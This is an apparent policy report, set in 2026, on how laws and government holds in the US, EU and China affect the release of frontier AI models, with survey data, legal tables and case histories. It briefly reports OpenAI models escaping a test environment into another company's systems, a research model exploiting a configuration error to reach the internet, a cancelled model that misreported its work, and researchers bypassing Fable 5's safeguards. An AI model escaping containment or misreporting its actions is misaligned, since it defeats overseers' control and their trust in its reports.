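Official surveys in Europe include a question about why firms that have considered AI do not use it. The question goes only to firms with at least ten employees, which can give several reasons. The EU figures come from AI World and BCCI (the Bulgarian chamber of commerce), and the German figures come from Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025).

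| Reason for not using AI | EU, 2025 | Germany, 2024 | Germany, 2024, firms with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise or knowledge | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| Lack of clarity about legal consequences | 54% | 58% | 58% |
| Data protection and privacy concerns | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| Too costly | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Not useful | 18% | 21% | 12% |

Firms named legal uncertainty more often than cost, and about three times as often as a lack of usefulness. According to BCCI, the share of EU firms naming legal uncertainty rose by about one percentage point between 2024 and 2025, while the share saying AI was not useful fell by almost three. On these answers alone, the law looks like a bigger obstacle than weak benefits.

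However, only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI without using it. Another 20% used it, and about 69% had done neither. About 6% of all firms named legal uncertainty as a reason for not using AI, and 4% named cost. Many of the firms that had never considered AI presumably saw no use for it. In North Carolina, businesses with no plans to adopt AI most often said it was "not applicable" to them, and the second most common reason was not knowing what it can do. Small firms in the euro area are also more likely to see AI as irrelevant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

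A lack of expertise, the most common answer in the table, has more to do with weak returns than with regulation. A firm that does not know how to use AI well will gain little from it, as the startup trial suggests, and will not pay much for it.

Legal uncertainty also doesn't mean that a law restricts frontier models. A firm may be unsure who is liable for a chatbot's mistake, or whether it can give the chatbot customers' data, and those doubts could remain even if governments repealed every rule aimed at AI developers. The survey question covers all kinds of AI, including simple text analysis. Although EU law applies in every member state, 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 5.2% of Romanian firms. Skills, industry and management probably explain more of that difference than the law does.

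Legal doubts can still reduce developers' revenue, because customers who are afraid to use a model do not pay for it. Firms complained about a lack of clarity, so a new regulation that settled who is liable could lead some of them to buy more AI, even if it also raised developers' costs.

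## What the law lets governments do to a frontier model

The legal doubts that keep some firms from using AI are mostly about what those firms may do with it. Fewer laws apply to the developers of frontier models, and most only require them to publish documents or report accidents. A law constrains deployment much more if it lets a government delay a release or order a model off the market. The thresholds in the table are measured in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

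| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires or allows | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500m | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar duties, plus registration and a fee | $1m, or $3m for later violations (summaries differ) | January 2027 |
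| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of cyber capability | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None | June 2026 |
| "Is informed" letter under export law | Any company the Commerce Department names | Licence before export | For wilful violations, $1m and 20 years in prison | On receipt |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger developers | Reports, audits, emergency orders to stop | $10m a day; 10 years in prison | Still a bill |
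| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, testing, incident reports; withdrawal on demand | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration before launch | Suspension of the service | August 2023 |

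### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, although some provisions start later (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*). Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (text reproduced in ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

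Developers must also publish a report before they deploy a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They do not need California's approval of the report, so they can release the model as soon as the report is out. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) contrasts this with 2024 proposals that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch".

The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), also applies to a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that had promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk would therefore break the law by releasing one. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, and the fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

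New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that version and replaced it with disclosure duties closer to California's. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the amendments also added the $500 million revenue threshold.

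The final Act does put one condition on deployment. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so any established developer can easily comply. The fine for not complying is $1,000 a day, equal to about half a second of Anthropic's revenue.

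Summaries of the Act differ on the maximum penalty for other violations. BillTrack50 (2026) gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives $1 million per violation. The difference hardly matters to a company of Anthropic's size. The power to make further rules could matter more, because it could add to developers' duties without a new statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator has this power.

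The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute that overrides them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that existing federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state laws. Unless a court or Congress decides otherwise, developers must comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

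The EU's AI Act requires more from developers, and its main threshold is ten times lower. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but they do not need permission to release the model.

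The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models. It may encourage some of the European firms that named legal uncertainty as a reason for not using AI, although it can also prolong that uncertainty.

### Outside audits

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require one from the larger developers. The bill has three tiers:

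| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; notice of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI development spending over three years | Safety framework, registration, yearly audit of whether it follows the framework |
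| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of such spending over three years | Continuing assessment of whether its safety measures are good enough |

The yearly audit checks only whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with weak promises could pass. In the top tier's assessment, a government-licensed verification organisation would judge, at least every six months, whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh them.

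If the organisation found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill does not require a favourable opinion before release, and rejecting the organisation's advice is not on its list of punishable violations. But if the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the developer to stop.

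Each violation of the reporting and audit duties could cost up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce the duties, including the duty to follow the published framework. An injunction could in principle block a release, which a fine of this size probably wouldn't do.

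As introduced in July, the bill would override state laws on these subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a new summary that replaced this with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the sponsors had not released the full revised text by late November. Under the new version, a developer might have to comply with both the federal law and several stricter state laws.

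The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What compliance costs

The CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure therefore doesn't measure what a developer spends on compliance.

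A hypothetical developer that employed 200 people at $500,000 each to comply with all these laws would spend $100 million a year. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and even five times as much would be less than 1%. The same team would cost a company just above California's $500 million threshold about a fifth of its revenue, though a smaller company would presumably need fewer people. Paperwork is therefore more likely to discourage a new competitor than to hold back OpenAI or Anthropic.

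European fines are large enough to affect a frontier developer's accounts. At Anthropic's current sales, a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be about $2 billion. A company that could comply for $100 million would have little reason to risk such a fine.

A delayed release can easily cost more than the paperwork. In the earlier example of a model that earns $300 million a month after serving costs, a 30-day wait would cost three times as much as the compliance team does in a year. A developer could avoid much of this loss by letting officials examine the model while internal testing is still under way.

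### Government access before release

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers this kind of early access. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for up to 30 days of government access to a model. The government and the developer together choose which trusted partners get the model next.

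The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model dangerous in some other way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, would fall outside the order unless it also reached the cyber threshold.

Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order. However, section 5 leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days later.

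The 30-day limit also covers only the period before trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have it before the public does, so a developer that cooperates fully could wait much longer than 30 days for a general release.

Mondaq (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order allowed 90 days of government access, and it expects participation to become close to compulsory in practice. A developer that declines could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) goes further and treats the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The text of the order does not support that description, though a developer under pressure to take part might see little practical difference from licensing.

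The administration completed the framework in August, and the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials did not publish it. The order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner reported the same in mid-October.

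The secrecy makes it harder for developers outside the meeting to plan a release, since they may not know whether the framework covers their model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends having federally funded research centres assess the models and making the criteria for trusted partners public. Outside assessors might catch mistakes, but they would also lengthen the review.

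Open-weight models are exempt for now. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering whether to include them. An early check would arguably matter more for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once users have downloaded them.

The Commerce Department also has testing agreements with individual developers. In May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). The tests give officials information about a model, but officials would need some other power to block its release if the developer refused to hold it back.

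### Export letters

The June order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement works as a ban until the government grants the licence. The Commerce Department can send these letters privately, without first writing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Public restrictions often follow such letters.

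Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

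It is doubtful that these powers extend to ordinary use of an AI model. Someone who sends Claude a question gets an answer, not the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department currently lacks that power.

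The letter was also unusually broad. The military-intelligence regulation concerns specific countries, but the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had some factual basis for concern, since the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. That justifies restricting Chinese or Russian intelligence services more easily than it justifies restricting a Canadian law firm.

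Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority. The court may never rule on that claim, because Fable 5 is already back on sale. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the court review that usually applies to government agencies. A developer that received another letter would therefore probably have to comply with it before contesting it.

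If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the power would have a much firmer legal basis. Commerce could also replace private letters with a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing temporary category for newly controlled technologies, so that every developer would know which capabilities require a licence. Developers could plan around such a rule more easily, but it could also cover many more models than a letter to one company.

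An export control does not in itself prevent sales to Americans. In June, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could do so during another order could keep a large part of its business, though it would still lose its foreign customers and might have to keep foreign employees away from the model.

### Emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue orders covering a model's development, deployment and internal use to address an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users and purposes, and would normally apply to modified versions too. An export letter could hardly cover internal use of the model by a developer's American staff.

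The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. Even without a renewal, the two orders together could last:

45 days + 90 days = 135 days

That is slightly longer than GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's leading model. An order could therefore last for most of a model's commercial life before the secretary had to renew it.

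A developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have to justify the order and decide within 30 days of the request. But no court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. A hold as short as the 19-day one on Fable 5 could end before a judge could consider it.

A developer that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day per violation, or about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. It might choose to pay if that were the only penalty. But the bill also allows prison sentences of up to 10 years for wilful violations and requires courts to enforce the order, which makes open defiance very unlikely.

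The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose. It might still send one and give a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign intelligence service would get the model, and a court would then have to decide what the real reason was. The bill could therefore make improvised holds rarer and longer holds much more likely to survive in court.

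### Powers in Europe and China

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses faces the 3% fine.

This power has a clearer legal basis than the American export letters and no fixed time limit. But it applies only to the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. The Commission can also try several milder options first, including a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer binding commitments.

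China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and registration before a company launches a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement to chatbots. They can delay a launch by withholding registration, and can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the public in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models there, so the measures mainly constrain Chinese developers.

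In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under the Anthropic letter, that kind of access counted as an export. China's draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and apply simplified licensing to new open-source exports.

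Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the final rules slowed the release of new Chinese open-weight models, they could reduce deployment of Chinese models abroad. American developers would also face less pressure to cut their prices, which could improve the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic.

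An export letter is the only American measure now in force that lets the government directly force an unwilling developer to withhold a model, and the courts might not uphold it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require paperwork for a release, and the executive order depends on the developer's consent. The Commission and the Chinese authorities have much firmer legal authority to stop a model in their own markets. A long suspension across the United States would be far easier to defend in court if Congress passed something like section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

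## Cases in which a frontier model was held back or withdrawn

The Commerce Department has sent only one publicly known export letter about a frontier model. The resulting ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and the main model was unavailable to the public for 19. Other holds in 2026 lacked that legal force, and developers chose some of the longest holds themselves.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

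Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners for defensive security work. The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the public had Fable 5 for three days.

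The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic later reported that several older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. If so, the ban did little to keep attackers from getting those results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before it improved them.

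Customers could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model, but switching was not always simple. A guide for companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that firms that had built Fable 5 into their own software could face interruptions even if all their staff were American. Foreign customers had even less protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

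The shutdown may have made some customers more cautious. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck, who thinks security managers are now wary of depending on a model that can disappear from the world market. But any caution did not stop Anthropic from growing strongly in the following quarter.

A shortage of chips would have limited some subscribers' use of Fable 5 even without the ban. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge subscribers for what they used until it had enough computing capacity. Because of the ban, subscribers therefore lost ten days of included use and about eight days of paid use. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic included it for another week, for up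 to half of each subscriber's weekly limit.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it removed the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Keeping these promises still costs Anthropic money after the ban, though probably very little compared with its computing bill.

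Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Two weeks later, the government also held back a model from OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, so the risk to developers may extend beyond a feud with one company.

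### GPT-5.6

The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The US government had never asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials were concerned because the model's capabilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 did not reach the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety rules.

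Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that only about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 from 26 June. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Axios' *Scoop* reported on 7 July that the administration had approved a wider release. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

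OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the hold made GPT-5.6 safer or less useful. Altman expected the process to be much smoother for the next model. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he had objected less to the testing than to the government "picking the customers".

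The hold lasted 13 days, and the request probably delayed users' access by no more than that. OpenAI gave its uncertainty about how people might use the model as one reason for a phased release in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), so it might have started with a small group even without the request.

Along with its flagship, OpenAI held back Terra, a smaller version that performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. Most customers had to wait 13 days for this cheaper option. A security review of the strongest model can therefore reduce deployment of cheaper ones if the developer releases them together.

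The two federal holds overlapped from 26 June to 1 July. During those five days, most customers could not get the newest model from either OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could not replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.6. Older models from both companies remained available.

### Releases under the August framework

In July, federal control seemed likely to tighten. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said the government would decide which companies got early access to future models. The White House again denied that it approved releases. That same week, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it slowed itself down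 with rules. Chinese competition gives officials a strong reason to keep any hold on a model short.

The table shows what happened to five frontier releases after the administration completed its voluntary review framework in August.

| Model | First release | General release | Known reason for any delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Same day | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected organisations | Planned for the following days, to paying customers | OpenAI's own extra safety testing |
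| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to vetted partners | 13 October, to paying customers | Google's staged release, alongside a federal review |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Same day | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November (date of its safety report) | November | None reported |

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after finding that it might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI still released the model widely but limited access to its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

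Gemini 4 Argon is the most ambiguous case. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September as "rolling out soon", but only Google staff and vetted partners could use it at first. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports that Google wanted cyber defenders to have the model first and was also taking part in the government's voluntary review. Outsiders cannot tell which of these determined the release date. Paying customers waited 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6.

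Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that free users of Gemini still had no access to Argon after 13 October. Google has not tied this to the review, and the cost of serving free users is a more likely explanation. If so, a commercial limit kept the model from more people, and for longer, than the review did.

Anthropic had no reported trouble releasing its later models. Teresa Carlson, who runs its public-sector business, said the company had worked very closely with the White House to release models as quickly as possible (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*). In November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users and limited Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass Anthropic's own checks (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

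Five releases without a known government-imposed hold are encouraging for developers, but five is a small number. Suppose that every release had the same independent chance of a hold. Even if that chance were 45%, all five would escape about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

The record since August rules out a policy of holding back most new models, but not a policy of holding back every third one.

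Reviews could also delay a launch without the public knowing. If a developer finished its own tests before officials began theirs, the launch could slip by up to a month. Outsiders also cannot check which models officials should have reviewed, because the threshold and the framework are secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

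### Models and features kept out of Europe

European regulators have mostly affected AI releases through data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said the company had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their personal data.

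Even if Italy had accounted for 2% of ChatGPT's use, losing Italian users for four weeks would equal losing all users worldwide for only about half a day. But regional restrictions can last much longer than the American holds. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, but not in the EU until 13 July, 114 days later. Ireland's data protection regulator had said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.

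In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which can interpret images, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. That autumn, the licence for its Llama 3.2 image models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. No regulator had banned the models. Meta may also have hoped to put pressure on European lawmakers, so its explanation does not prove that the law made a release impossible.

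The Fable 5 shutdown had a wider effect than any of these restrictions because it began in the developer's home country. A company can usually block one region and keep selling elsewhere, but the American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 everywhere, so European users lost access even though no European regulator had acted.

### Developers' own restrictions and pauses

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for longer than the government later kept Fable 5 off the market. It introduced the model on 7 April 2026 but, citing its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations, about 150 in all, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has similar capabilities, to the public 63 days later. In the last month of that wait, it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards by moving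 staff from other teams.

OpenAI's two pauses applied to training, and its existing products stayed on sale. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons. In July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had early evidence that its next model might reach the critical cyber threshold. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

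The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

The pauses totaled about 25 days, but they probably delayed later models by a different amount. Smaller-scale training continued after the first pause, and researchers can do other useful work while a large run is on hold. But rebuilding secure systems took longer than the pauses themselves, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. New monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers, which leaves fewer chips for customers and training.

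In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about the steps it had taken to complete a task. The safety report for GPT-6.1 Astra's successor is dated 17 November, so users waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better flagship, though they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

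The cancellation may have cost OpenAI revenue. Its sales stalled in October and November, when it would have been selling GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers were also moving to Anthropic in those weeks, and a new flagship might have kept some of them. Nobody can say how much of the weak autumn revenue, if any, resulted from the company's caution.

### Safety, politics or commercial interest?

Of the holds that were not legally binding, the one on GPT-5.6 most clearly reflects fear of the government. According to The Information, Altman told staff that accepting the government's request was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. He evidently chose a short delay over the risk of a longer one.

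Fear of government action is a weaker explanation for the restriction on Mythos Preview. Anthropic acted two months before the executive order and the export letter. Its existing dispute with the Pentagon concerned the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not their hacking ability. A shortage of chips may have made the decision easier, since Anthropic could not initially serve everyone who wanted Fable 5 either.

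OpenAI was under much more political pressure when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Another incident could have led to tougher rules. But the fault OpenAI described, that the model took shortcuts and misreported its work, would also have annoyed customers. A company could well cancel such a model even without a regulator to worry about.

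OpenAI's pauses also had specific causes that can explain them without politics. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes pursued aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary. If fear of Washington had been the main reason for pausing, Anthropic should have had at least as much reason to pause, because it was the only developer to have received an export letter.

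OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. This is some evidence against the idea that it restrains itself mainly to avoid regulation, though it could still prefer a moderate law to a stricter one, or want a law that also slows its competitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company's new safety requirements were slowing its releases. A law that imposed the same requirements on every developer would reduce the commercial disadvantage of caution.

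None of these holds seems to have been caused by a shortage of money. OpenAI and Anthropic both had ample reserves, and the restrictions delayed sales and saved little. Commercial interest may have affected how long the holds lasted, because a developer loses more by waiting when its competitors are releasing better models.

### Days lost in each case

| Case | Who decided | Who lacked access | Days |
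|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department, by legal order | Everyone | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | All but about 20 companies | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, during a federal review | All but its staff and vetted partners | 13 for paying customers, longer for free users |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | All but about 150 organisations | 63 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Everyone | 17–47 |
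| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italian regulator | Users in Italy | 28 |
| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Google, with a regulator asking questions | Users in the EU | 114 |

The two federal holds account for 32 lost days in total. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra account for 80–110, about three times as many. Neither total includes Gemini 4 Argon because the cause in that case is unclear.

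Some of these days matter more than others. The Fable 5 order interrupted work people were already doing, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had come to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview safely and in large volumes in April, which is doubtful. If Anthropic lacked the safeguards or the chips, some of the 63 days were time it needed to finish the product.

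The effect on total deployment was small in any case. If each federal hold removed 10% of worldwide frontier use, which is probably too high because users had close substitutes, the loss was:

32 days × 10% = 3.2 days of deployment

That is less than 1% of the year.

One administration imposed both federal holds within two weeks, when it had no settled procedure for reviewing models. They are therefore a poor guide to how often a later government would act, or how long it would keep a model off the market after a serious accident. The 2026 holds were short partly because little harm had occurred. Anthropic needed only to improve a filter, and officials did not have to answer to any victims.

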